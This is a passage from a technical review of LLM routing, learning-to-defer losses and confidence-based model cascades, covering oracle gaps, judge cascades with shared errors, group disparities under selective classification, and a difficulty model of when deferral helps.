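Here $q_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $q_{\perp j}$ the probability of deferring to expert $j$. At the optimum, each output is the true chance that its choice is right, divided by $1 + \sum_j \alpha_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the chance that expert $j$ is right. The best choice still has the highest output, but adding experts brings the outputs closer together. If the best class has a 0.95 chance of being right and each of five experts has a 0.9 chance, the outputs are 0.173 for the class and 0.164 for each expert, so the margin shrinks from 0.05 to 0.009.

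The loss also weights examples unequally. At the same probabilities, an example that all five experts get right pushes the wrong classes down six times as hard as one that no expert gets right. The classifier therefore learns least from the examples where it has no correct expert to defer to.

The PiCCE method limits this effect by rewarding only one right expert per example, the one with the highest current output. Montreuil and colleagues show that this can leave a specialist with little or no reward even when it is right. The example below has two classes and two experts, both of which are right.

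| Output | Current probability | Push when every right expert gets a reward | Push when only the leader gets one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class | 0.3 | Up 0.1 | Up 0.4 |
| Wrong class | 0.2 | Down 0.6 | Down 0.4 |
| Expert A | 0.3 | Up 0.1 | Up 0.4 |
| Expert B | 0.2 | Up 0.4 | Down 0.4 |

Under PiCCE, training lowers expert B's score just as it lowers the wrong class's, even though B was right. It raises expert A's score, so A is even further ahead on the next similar example. If B specializes in a rare subject and A is a decent generalist, B's score may never recover.

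Montreuil and colleagues instead keep one softmax for the classes and give each expert a separate yes-or-no probability. Expert B's probability rises whenever B is right, whether or not A is also right. In simulations this method preserved rare specialists, and on Fashion-MNIST it did better than the summed loss in all 36 matched comparisons.

### What an oracle could gain

Researchers usually judge a router against the oracle, which is right whenever at least one model in the pool is. If $Y_{i,m}$ is 1 when model $m$ gets query $i$ right and 0 otherwise, the oracle's accuracy on $N$ queries is

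$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_m Y_{i,m}$$

A small example has three models and five queries.

| Query | Model A | Model B | Model C | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The oracle beats each individual model because B answers query 4 correctly and A does not. The oracle's lead over the best single model is always the share of queries that the best model gets wrong and some other model gets right. A router can achieve that lead only if it identifies those queries in advance and still sends A the queries that only A gets right, such as query 3.

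### The routing plateau

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, with up to six text encoders each. They trained and tuned all the methods on the same data, which the papers introducing the methods had generally not done. The table gives the main results, ignoring cost. A query counts as hard if at least one model gets it right but no more than three do (or no more than 33 in the pool of 112 models).

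| Benchmark | Models in pool | Best method | Spread of top five methods | Best method's gap to oracle | Hard queries, share of total | Hard queries, share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 11 | 80.4% | 0.04 points | 11.3 points | 13.2% | 64.1% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.4% | 0.07 points | 14.3 points | 14.0% | 64.8% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.1% | 0.23 points | 12.7 points | 16.0% | 68.0% |
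| CARROT/SPROUT | 13 | 86.9% | 0.21 points | 11.1 points | 8.5% | 53.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.5% | 0.52 points | 30.5 points | 43.2% | 80.7% |

The top five methods differed by 0.22 points on average, and none of the differences the researchers could test was statistically significant. Plain nearest neighbours ranked in the top three on every benchmark. The oracle beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points and beat the best router by roughly 10 to 30, so routing captured only a small part of the possible gain.

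Lu and colleagues argue that routers mostly learn which models are good overall. The routers they examined chose each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries. They favoured the strongest model, although the models that answered hard queries correctly were spread across the pool. Nearest-neighbour routers got 33% to 48% of the hard queries right, and the trained routers did about the same.

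Routers can reach similar accuracy while choosing different models. Pairs of leading routers picked different models on up to 70% of the queries, but the median difference in their accuracy was 0.3 to 0.6 points. On the queries where they differed, each router's choice did better than the other's about as often as it did worse.

*LLMRouterBench*, by Li and colleagues, covers 33 models in two pools, one of 20 small models and one of 13 large ones. Shihab and colleagues collect the average accuracies for the small pool. Choosing a model at random scores 48.8%, the best single model scores 68.0%, and the best router, Avengers, scores 71.9%. Picking the best model for each test dataset with hindsight scores 73.1%, and an oracle that picks the best model for each query scores 91.6%. Avengers is thus about one point below the best choice per dataset and almost 20 points below the best choice per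 query.

The same pattern appears on the 410 test queries (11.9% of the total) that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly. Avengers scored 24.6% on them, and EmbedLLM, which learns compact descriptions of models and queries, scored 23.2%. Both beat picking a model at random, which would score at most 15%, but they still failed on about three quarters of these queries.

*Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues, 2026) explains why nearest-neighbour routers do so well. Of a query's 100 nearest training queries, 95.5% came from the query's own source dataset on RouterBench and 97.3% on SPROUT, so the router works much like a lookup of the best model for each dataset. When the researchers removed a query's own dataset from the training data, most of its neighbours came from a single other dataset, often one with a similar topic or format but a different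 best model. The router then did no better than always using the best single model.

### More data and better encoders

A router might fail on hard queries because it has seen too few of them. To test this, Lu and colleagues expanded the training set for their pool of nine models from 23,027 to 302,371 queries. They also tried a text encoder three times as large, and fine-tuned the encoder for routing instead of leaving it fixed. The figures below are averages over eight routers, which started at 68.14%.

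| Change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger encoder | 0.13 points |
| More data | 0.47 points |
| Fine-tuning | 0.42 points |
| More data and fine-tuning | 1.19 points |
| All three | 1.24 points |

With extra data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning, the routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle. Nearest neighbours, with the same data and encoder but no fine-tuning, reached 69.38%, the same as the average of the eight fine-tuned routers.

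Lu and colleagues conclude that the query alone may not contain enough information to route it well, and suggest also giving routers part of a model's answer or its confidence after a first attempt. Their experiments make a shortage of training data an unlikely explanation for poor routing, but don't prove that the query lacks the information, since another method might extract it. Shihab and colleagues argue more generally that a router's failure establishes a limit only for similar routers.

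### How much of the gap is luck?

Part of the oracle gap may be impossible to close. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions by each tossing their own coin. Each gets 50% right, and at least one is right 75% of the time, so the oracle scores 75%. No router could beat 50%, because nothing in the question predicts how a coin will land.

The effect grows with the size of the pool. If nine models guess independently among four options, at least one is right on 92% of questions. Lu and colleagues checked for this by asking each of their nine models 5,000 queries ten times and counting a model as right only if most of its answers were. This would cut the oracle's score for nine guessing models from 92% to about 16%, but in the experiment the score fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. With the router's accuracy held at its original value, the gap between the oracle and the best router shrank from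 14.3 to 13.3 points, so chance variation between answers explains only about one point of the gap.

This check doesn't remove other kinds of luck. A model that always chooses the first option when it can't answer a question will be right on some questions all ten times. Some tasks in the benchmark also give partial credit for overlap with a reference answer. Because the oracle in the main comparison takes the best of nine scores, it can gain from differences in wording even when all nine models state the same fact. This may be one reason the gap was 15.6 points on reading and question answering but 6.5 on mathematics.

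Shihab and colleagues address a different source of error, the small number of test questions. An ordinary confidence interval for the gap between the oracle and the best single model is invalid if the same questions are used to pick that model and to measure the gap. They instead compute an interval for the oracle's accuracy and one for each model's, wide enough that all of them hold at once with 95% probability. Their lower bound on the gap is the lower end of the oracle's interval minus the highest upper end among the single models' intervals.

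They applied this to eight small models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In HellaSwag, one of the four tests, a model picks the most sensible ending to a short passage.

| Test | Questions | Best single model | Oracle | Measured gap | Certified range of the gap | Best router's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 300 | 87.3% | 97.0% | 9.7 | 1.6 to 18.1 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 300 | 65.7% | 93.7% | 28.0 | 16.2 to 39.3 | 2.6 |
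| GSM8K (mathematics) | 200 | 66.0% | 86.0% | 20.0 | 4.1 to 35.6 | 1.5 |
| MMLU (exams) | 300 | 60.7% | 91.3% | 30.7 | 18.1 to 42.6 | 2.3 |

The best router's measured improvement over the best single model was 7.5% to 14.4% of the gap, which amounts to four questions on ARC and three on GSM8K. After allowing for having tried several policies, the researchers could not certify any gain over the best single model on any of the four tests.

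The certified ranges are evidence that the gap would persist on new questions of the same kind, but a router may still be unable to use it, because part of the gap may come from lucky guesses. Three of the four tests are multiple choice with four options, and if eight models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 90% of the questions. GSM8K is better evidence because a model rarely guesses a number correctly, and the certified range there allows a gap as small as 4.1 points.

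Shihab and colleagues also tested selectors that run all eight models and choose among their answers. The best of these on ARC, a verifier that reads the answers, reached 89.3%, only 0.6 points above the best router, and it did poorly elsewhere. Even seeing complete answers may not be enough to choose the right model, which is a reason for caution about the proposal to route on partial answers. However, these were small models, and a stronger verifier might do better.

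### Tests with real specialists

Routing should be easier when the pool contains real specialists, because the subject of a query is then a strong clue. The Qwen experiment of Dekoninck and colleagues fits this expectation, since the router clearly beat the cascades when the pool had one model for mathematics and one for programming. But a model's name is a poor guide to what it is good at, and its test results are a better guide. In *LLMRouterBench*, a medical version of Llama scored 68.5% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. A general Llama model of the same size scored 68.3%, and four other general models scored between 71.0% and 81.6%. The finance specialist Fin-R1 ranked in the middle of the strong models on financial questions but tied for first place on HumanEval, a programming test.

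*ScoutRoute* (Bharucha and Pandhare, 2026) routes queries among five models, including specialists in mathematics and programming. A small "scout" model with about a billion parameters processes each query, and simple classifiers on its activations estimate which of the five models will succeed. The system was right on 67.8% of the test queries, compared with 35.5% for random choice and 82.7% for the oracle. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of the best single model, so it is unclear how much the routing helped.

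In each specialist subject, ScoutRoute sent about 72% of queries to the designated specialist. The programming specialist got 67.5% of its queries right, while the models that received the other 32 programming queries got 5 right (15.6%). Bharucha and Pandhare take this as support for requiring strong evidence before switching away from a specialist. But the router may have switched to other models on the hardest problems, which the specialist would also have failed. The paper includes no results for the specialist on those 32 problems.

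Specialists can also be built as adapters, which are small sets of weight changes to a shared base model. Adapters take up less memory than separate models, so one computer can hold dozens of them. In *Adaptive Minds* (Shekar and Krishnan, 2026), the base model reads a short description of each adapter and picks one. With 30 adapters, it made an acceptable choice on 59 of 60 hand-picked queries (98.3%), compared with 31.7% for keyword matching. For some queries, several related adapters counted as acceptable. The test measured whether the router recognised the subject, which is easier than predicting whether the chosen adapter would answer correctly.

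The adapters raised accuracy by 4.6 to 84.0 points over the base model on nine kinds of task. The router came within 5 points of always using the right specialist, but only on benchmarks whose queries showed their subject. A query such as "Is the following statement true?" followed by an everyday sentence doesn't indicate which adapter was trained on that kind of task. Better descriptions of the adapters can't solve this, because the query lacks the needed information. If two specialists look equally promising for every query the router can distinguish, it can do no better than using the same model each time.

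Routing among specialists within one subject is similarly difficult. *MedRouter* (Cao, Lu et al., 2026) tested six medical models on eight sets of medical questions, some with images. Every query was medical, so recognising the subject didn't help to choose among the models. The best single model scored 42.5%. Choosing the best model for each dataset raised this only to 43.6%, because one model was the best on all four sets of text questions. The oracle scored 64.3%. A nearest-neighbour router scored 42.5% and a router with a fine-tuned encoder scored 42.6%, so neither was meaningfully better than the best single model.

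### Choosing a pool first

A system can also narrow the candidates to a few models and then decide among them with more information. The engineer may choose these models once for all queries, or the router may choose a different set for each query.

Average accuracy is the wrong criterion for choosing a fixed pool of models. In the example with five queries, models B and C are both right on 40%. If the system already includes A, adding B raises the oracle's accuracy from 60% to 80%, while adding C leaves it at 60%. Shihab and colleagues prove that a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the model that covers the most remaining failures, achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage for a pool of that size. It averaged 99.7% of the best possible coverage on the data used to choose the pool. But on new data, its pools were usually no better than many random ones, and higher coverage didn't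 make routers more accurate.

Li and colleagues also find diminishing returns from adding models. When the oracle chose the model, a small pool of the most accurate models did better than a larger random pool. But a pool can also be too small. The routers that chose between only two large models, GPT-5 and the much cheaper Qwen3-235B, struggled to save money without falling below GPT-5's accuracy, while the best routers over all 13 models matched GPT-5 at up to 31.7% lower cost.

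For each query, MedRouter estimates separately whether each specialist is worth consulting. It runs those that score at least 0.5 and gives their answers to a general model with about 2 billion parameters, which writes the final answer. Cao and colleagues first trained the router to predict which specialists would be right, then refined it by reinforcement learning, with the highest reward when the specialists' answers turned a wrong final answer into a right one.

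The results were better than for picking one specialist.

| System | Average accuracy, Qwen3.5-2B as final model | Average accuracy, Gemma-4-E2B as final model |
|---|---|---|
| Final model alone | 37.1% | 36.9% |
| Final model with answers from all specialists | 38.7% | 40.3% |
| MedRouter | 45.9% | 46.1% |

Consulting a chosen few specialists helped much more than consulting all of them, so most of the gain comes from choosing which ones to consult. MedRouter also correctly answered 332 questions that no specialist got right. But it scored 18 points below the oracle, did worse than the best specialist on one set of radiology images, and runs several models for many queries.

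MedRouter consults its specialists together, whereas a cascade would call them one at a time and stop early. Dekoninck and colleagues propose such a design, called cascade routing. After each answer, the system either stops or chooses which model to run next, and it may skip models that a fixed cascade would have to run. Adaptive Minds makes a similar decision before the answer is complete. It measures the base model's uncertainty over the first 16 tokens of its response, sends clear cases to a single adapter, and lets the base model consult several adapters in turn when uncertainty is high. Shekar and Krishnan chose its thresholds on their own validation queries and left testing other values to later work.

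In the example with five queries, the router could narrow the pool to A and B, run A first and call B only when A has low confidence. If A has low confidence only on queries 4 and 5, the system matches the oracle's 80% but needs seven model runs, compared with five for a router. If A has high confidence in its wrong answer to query 4, the system keeps that answer and stays at 60%.

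## Which hard inputs does the first stage wrongly keep?

In the worked example from the first section, the first stage made 40 confident errors among the 800 inputs it kept, and no second stage could have corrected them. Confident errors may not be spread evenly, and they do more damage if most of them fall on hard inputs. This damage may not be obvious from overall accuracy, which in the example was 91% for the cascade and would have been 92% for the second stage alone.

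Suppose we run a dozen other models on the same 1,000 inputs and pick out the 100 that the most models get wrong. The first stage keeps 40 of these and defers 60.

| Inputs | Number | Cascade right | Second stage alone right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest 100, kept | 40 | 10 | 24 |
| Hardest 100, deferred | 60 | 36 | 36 |
| Other 900, kept | 760 | 750 | 746 |
| Other 900, deferred | 140 | 114 | 114 |
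| All | 1,000 | 910 | 920 |

On the hardest 100 inputs, the cascade scores 46% and the second stage alone would score 60%. A loss of fourteen points there appears as a loss of one point overall. The total also hides a little of the loss because the first stage does slightly better than the second on the other kept inputs. (This drops the first section's simplifying assumption that the second stage is right wherever the first stage is.)

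For any group of inputs, the loss compared with running the second stage on everything depends only on the kept ones:

$$\text{loss} = k\,(A_2 - A_1)$$

Compared with sending every input to the second stage, the cascade lowers a group's accuracy by $k(A_2 - A_1)$, where $k$ is the share of the group that the first stage keeps, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two stages' accuracies on those kept inputs. The loss is 0.40 × (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.14 for the hardest 100 inputs and 0.80 × (0.9625 − 0.95) = 0.01 for all 1,000.

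The first stage's confidence does reflect difficulty in this example, since the stage defers 60% of the hardest inputs and only 16% of the others. The AUROC of its confidence over all 1,000 inputs could be high even if confidence ranked the answers to the hardest 100 no better than chance, because that figure mostly compares wrong answers with right answers to easy inputs. Training methods such as Gatekeeper are meant to lower $k$ on hard inputs by making the small model less confident in its wrong answers. Raising the threshold also lowers $k$, but it defers more easy inputs.

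### When a wrong answer looks better

Researchers often use a language model to judge which of two answers to a question is better, and a cheap judge can pass uncertain cases to an expensive one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such a cascade. The first stage was JEV, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of verdicts and returns a probability for each without writing any text. The second stage was OpenAI's GPT-6, which cost 277 times as much per judgement.

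One of their tests used RM-Bench, which has each right and wrong answer in three styles, from concise to long and heavily formatted. A pair counts as hard if the wrong answer is more elaborate than the right one. "Hard" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because GPT-6 still gets 90.1% of these pairs right. Each row of the table covers 1,500 pairs from the same 500 questions.

| Pairs | AUROC of JEV's confidence | Verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 | Wrong among them |
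|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (right answer more elaborate) | 0.870 | 909 | 14 (1.5%) |
| Same style | 0.839 | 839 | 25 (3.0%) |
| Hard (wrong answer more elaborate) | 0.764 | 720 | 57 (7.9%) |

JEV's confidence fell on the hard pairs, but not by enough. With a threshold of 0.9, the cascade would defer 44% of the same-style pairs and 52% of the hard ones, although the rate of confident errors was more than twice as high on the hard ones. A stricter threshold removes most of these errors but defers more pairs.

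| Threshold | Hard pairs deferred | Errors among kept pairs | Accuracy as a share of GPT-6's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 52% | 57 of 720 | 98.9% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 31 of 569 | 99.6% |
| 0.99 | 76% | 5 of 354 | 100% |

At 0.9 the cascade scored 89.1%, one point below GPT-6 alone, which is 15 pairs out of 1,500. JEV kept 57 wrong verdicts, but running GPT-6 on all the kept pairs would have produced a net gain of only 15 right answers, because GPT-6 makes some of the same mistakes and fails on some pairs that JEV judges correctly.

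The loss in this test is much smaller than the fourteen points in the worked example, but other cascades in the same study came closer to that example. Li, Miao and colleagues chose each cascade's threshold on 96 labelled pairs, aiming to stay within two points of the second stage's accuracy. They then tested it on 1,340 pairs from RewardBench, which mostly tests ordinary preferences, and 270 from JudgeBench, which has difficult questions in reasoning, mathematics, programming and specialist knowledge. The table shows the cascade's accuracy minus the second stage's, in percentage points. The last column combines the two benchmarks, weighted by number of pairs.

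| First stage | Second stage | JudgeBench pairs deferred | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | GPT-6 | 64.8% | +1.27 | −0.74 | +0.93 |
| JEV | GPT-5.6 | 28.5% | +0.82 | −4.81 | −0.12 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-6 | 36.7% | +1.19 | −7.41 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-6 | 20.4% | +0.45 | −4.44 | −0.37 |

In the last three rows, the combined result is within half a point of the second stage, but the loss on JudgeBench, the difficult benchmark, is four to eight points. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the thresholds came from JudgeBench, so the easier pairs largely determined the choice.

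Choosing the threshold more carefully reduced the problem. In repeated simulations, a rule that only required the measured loss to stay within two points chose a threshold that lost more than that in 40–50% of runs. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points cut this to about 5% with 96 labels, and choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%. The researchers then ran the cautious rule live on 570 new pairs from two workloads where JEV was weak. It set thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, deferred 74% of the pairs, and matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but saved only a quarter of the cost.

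The study also grouped 4,850 judgements by how many of 13 other language models got them wrong. JEV was 13.1 points less accurate than GPT-6 on judgements that three to five of the models got wrong, and 15.3 points less accurate on those that six to nine got wrong. The two were almost equally accurate on judgements that all 13 got right, and equally accurate on those that at least ten got wrong, where both usually failed. The formula's $A_2 - A_1$ is close to zero for the easiest and hardest inputs, so wrongly keeping an input reduces accuracy most at intermediate difficulty.

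### Errors that both stages make

GPT-6 could hardly have helped when JEV's confidence was exactly 1. JEV was wrong on about 50 of the 2,332 judgements with that confidence, but the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but 2 of them.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had JEV and three fast language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, rate essays, dialogues and other texts against written criteria. They compared these ratings with human ratings and took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of seven tasks, 84 in all. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer exactly.

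Some repetition would happen anyway, because the models tend to be wrong in the same direction. To estimate how much, the researchers measured how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human rating, which predicted 50.3% repetition. When the first stage was Perplexity's Decider instead, the language models repeated 86.5% of the wrong answers, against an expected 47.9%.

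The language models repeated JEV's errors at the highest rate among the verdicts that a cascade would keep. Across the seven tasks, they repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of the errors in JEV's top confidence band. JEV's confidence still ranked its answers somewhat better than chance on six of the tasks, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.70, so JEV would have looked like a usable first stage.

An error that both stages make lowers $A_1$ and $A_2$ together, so keeping that input loses no accuracy compared with running the second stage on everything. Shared errors also limit the possible gain, because a cascade beats its second stage only through kept inputs that the first stage gets right and the second gets wrong. JEV's best cascade on each rating task had at most 14 such inputs. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that began with JEV and deferred to the fast models beat the best single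 judge by at most 2.7 points. They were still much cheaper, and on seven of nine tasks a cascade matched the best language model at less than half its cost.

Some sets of models overlap less. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, the later stages were weaker overall than the first, but the best cascades still beat the best single model by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five error types. The researchers picked the deferral rates on the same items they scored, so the gains are somewhat optimistic.

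Some shared errors may be errors in the labels. On rating tasks with several human raters, 62 of JEV's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. In the JEV and GPT-6 study, a member of the research team re-examined 55 judgements on which both models disagreed with the benchmark's label, without seeing the labels or the models' answers. After a second check of doubtful cases, the reviewers agreed with the label on 9, agreed with the models on 30, and reached no clear verdict on 16. A second stage that changed those 30 answers to match the labels would have raised the benchmark score, but the reviewers would have judged the new answers wrong.

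### The grading study

The student-scoring cascades in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* seem to show the opposite. Their measure of success is kappa, the agreement with the majority of three human scorers, corrected for chance (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The table uses the thresholds the study selected for its 2,100 scoring decisions.

| Models | Decisions deferred | Small model on kept decisions | Small model on deferred decisions | Large model on deferred decisions |
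|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 990 | 0.869 | 0.502 | 0.669 |
| Claude | 139 | 0.831 | 0.211 | 0.471 |
| Gemini | 263 | 0.828 | 0.250 | 0.513 |

The small models' kappa was 0.37 to 0.62 lower on the decisions they deferred, so their confidence picked out harder cases. The large models' kappa on those cases was 0.17 to 0.26 higher than the small models'.

This result is compatible with the shared errors because the two describe different inputs. The table shows that the deferred decisions were hard and that the large model helped with them, but not how many errors remained among the kept decisions. We can estimate that number roughly for the Claude pair. The small model, Haiku, made about 174 errors in total. If the kept decisions have the same balance of labels as the whole set, a kappa of 0.831 corresponds to about 94% accuracy, which leaves about 120 errors among the 1,961 kept decisions.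 Haiku was therefore confident in roughly 70% of its errors. Yet using the large model for every decision would have raised the overall kappa by only 0.017, so the large model must have either failed on most of those 120 too or made new mistakes that cancelled its corrections.

Label quality also differs between the studies. The grading study used only criteria on which human scorers agreed substantially, and its three scorers were unanimous on 90% of decisions. Haiku's confidence had an AUROC of 0.876 on the unanimous decisions and 0.620 on the 10% where the scorers split. For the small Gemini model, the AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.512. The rating tasks contained many more borderline labels. On the essay task, the raters' average was exactly halfway between two levels for 46.8% of items.

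The second stage's ability to correct errors matters at least as much. A model can work out the answers to JudgeBench questions, and GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors that way. On rating tasks the right answer is whatever the human raters decided, and the models received rewritten criteria instead of the raters' original instructions. The raters put 36.3% of the essay scores in the top two levels, but JEV and the three fast models put at most 4.2% there. A more capable model would still lack information about the raters' conventions, which may be why the providers' higher-priced models repeated 94.8% of JEV's confident errors. Rao and Callison-Burch present this explanation as exploratory, and training on similar data could also explain the shared errors.

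A cascade can also keep many errors that its second stage would have corrected. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) paired small and larger versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 on tests in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured how well low confidence identified the questions that only the larger model would get right. The average AUROC was 0.705 for classifying topics and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but 0.510 for a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, which is barely better than guessing.

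On that test, deferring half the questions by confidence gave accuracies of 20% to 25%, while an oracle deferring the same number would have reached 33% to 36%. The small models were often highly confident in wrong answers that the larger ones would have corrected. Part of the gap is probably luck, as it was for the router oracles, because even the larger models got only 24% to 29% of the questions right.

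### Groups that lose more

The hard inputs that a first stage wrongly keeps may come from one recognisable group. For example, a model that detects fluid around the lungs on X-rays can learn to rely on the presence of a chest tube, because doctors often treat the condition with one. It will then miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet. If the missing tube makes the model confident that a patient is healthy, a confidence threshold won't send the X-ray to the specialist model.

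Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this with models that refuse to answer when confidence is low. On five datasets, including chest X-rays, they raised the confidence threshold and measured the accuracy of the remaining answers for each group. Average accuracy always improved, but on CelebA, where the model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model refused more. On MNLI, the sentence-pair test mentioned earlier, every group improved, but unequally. When the model refused half of all inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

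Their explanation uses the margin $M$, which is the confidence of a right answer and minus the confidence of a wrong one. At a threshold $\tau$, the accuracy of the answers given is

$$\frac{P(M \ge \tau)}{P(M \ge \tau) + P(M \le -\tau)}$$

Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve's centre is at 0.5, accuracy is 69% with no threshold and 82% with a threshold of 1. If the centre is at −0.5, accuracy falls from 31% to 18%, because the group's most confident answers are mostly wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, a higher threshold improves a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and worsens it if it starts below.

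They also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but refused inputs without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group. The gap mostly closed after they trained the models with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst but requires group labels during training. Accuracy for the worst group then rose steadily with the threshold.

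These experiments measure only the answers a model gives. In a cascade, the second stage answers the rest, so the effect on a group also depends on how many of its inputs the first stage defers and how well the second stage handles them. The loss formula also applies to the inputs of a single group. A group with many confident errors loses most if the second stage would have corrected them.

Later work finds that the size of the disparity depends on the data and the confidence score. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. On Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, they first used the difference between the two highest scores as confidence, with a threshold meant to let the models answer 80% of images. The share of images answered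 in the least-answered group was 13.3 to 22.0 points below the overall share. Using the highest score alone narrowed this gap to between 4.0 and 6.2 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which shows 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

The background caused part of the problem on Waterbirds. Swapping a bird's background changed the difference between the two scores, so a water bird photographed on land was more likely to be refused. In a cascade with a capable second stage, deferring more of these images might help that group.

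Differences in deferral between groups can also be small or have an ordinary explanation. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that refusal can amplify disparities because models tend to be more uncertain about under-represented groups. But *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports that a system for predicting students' answers had similar refusal rates, 19–22%, for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. Rates varied more by age, from 15–18% for the youngest year groups to 22–29% for the oldest.

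For language models, the groups may be the speakers of different languages. Moslem and Kelleher warn that routing to save money could quietly lower quality for some users if difficult queries cluster in under-represented languages or non-standard writing styles. Hossen and colleagues found that using a single threshold for all four languages in their experiments made deferral rates differ by up to 30.33 points between languages. Giving each language the same quota of deferrals removed that difference with little effect on overall accuracy. Equal quotas don't guarantee equal accuracy, because the small model's accuracy differs by language and the larger model corrects a different share of its errors in each.

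## Does handing over help when every model finds the input hard?

In the judging experiments, GPT-6 had its largest advantage over JEV on items of intermediate difficulty and no advantage on items that nearly every model got wrong. A simple model from educational testing explains this pattern.

### Ability minus difficulty

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the model in 1960. It gives each student a number for ability, $\theta$, and each exam question a number for difficulty, $d$. The chance that the student answers correctly depends only on the difference:

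$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(\theta - d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - d)}}$$

A student whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Researchers now fit the formula that predicts this to language models, treating the models as students.

If the first stage has ability $\theta_1$ and the second stage a higher ability $\theta_2$, the gain from deferring an input of difficulty $d$ is

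$$g(d) = \sigma(\theta_2 - d) - \sigma(\theta_1 - d)$$

The curve $\sigma$ is steepest where its argument is 0 and flattens equally on both sides. The slope of $g$ is the steepness of $\sigma$ at $\theta_1 - d$ minus its steepness at $\theta_2 - d$, so it is zero only when $\theta_1 - d$ and $\theta_2 - d$ are equally far from 0 on opposite sides. This happens at $d = (\theta_1 + \theta_2)/2$, midway between the two abilities. The gain approaches 0 on very easy inputs, where both chances approach 1, and on very hard ones, where both approach 0. The table uses abilities of 0 and 2.

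| Difficulty | Chance first stage is right | Chance second stage is right | Gain from deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

With a deferral penalty of 0.1, the optimal rule defers inputs with difficulties between about −2 and 4. The first stage's chance of being right is 0.88 at the lower limit and 0.02 at the upper limit, so the first stage should keep the inputs it is almost sure to get wrong as well as those it will probably get right. A single confidence threshold cannot do this, because it first defers the inputs that the first stage is most likely to get wrong.

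Which inputs are hopeless depends on the pair of models. An input of difficulty 5 gains 0.04 in the table, but it would gain 0.46, the peak, if the two models had abilities of 4 and 6. The difficulty model also leaves out guessing. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so accuracy never gets close to 0 and hopeless questions are harder to tell from difficult ones.

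### The middle band in practice

*CodeRescue* (2026) examines when a coding agent should call a stronger model, using competitive programming problems in four difficulty tiers. On the easiest tier, the stronger model was no more reliable on average than the cheap one. Calling the stronger model was worthwhile on the second and third tiers. On the hardest tier, neither model succeeded reliably, and the extra calls were expensive and ineffective.

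Pishehvar and colleagues tested how well a problem's difficulty predicts a useful deferral, meaning one where only the large model is right. On the GSM8K school problems, the AUROC was 0.522, close to guessing. Difficulty still matters there, but AUROC measures whether a higher score means a higher chance of a useful deferral, and it is near 0.5 when that chance rises and then falls as problems get harder. They therefore replace each problem's difficulty with the share of useful deferrals among other problems of similar difficulty. They argue that a deferral signal has no value unless it beats this baseline, which needs no model call.

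An engineer can also use two thresholds and defer only the inputs whose scores fall between them. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) tries this with perturbation consistency, a score that reflects how stable a model's answers are when the problem changes slightly. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B answered the problems with the highest and lowest scores and passed the rest to GPT-5.5. At each budget, this was more accurate than the best alternative by 0.29 to 4.36 percentage points. With 280 test problems per small model, that is between one and twelve problems, and the paper calls the gains modest in most settings.

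### Why a third model seldom helps

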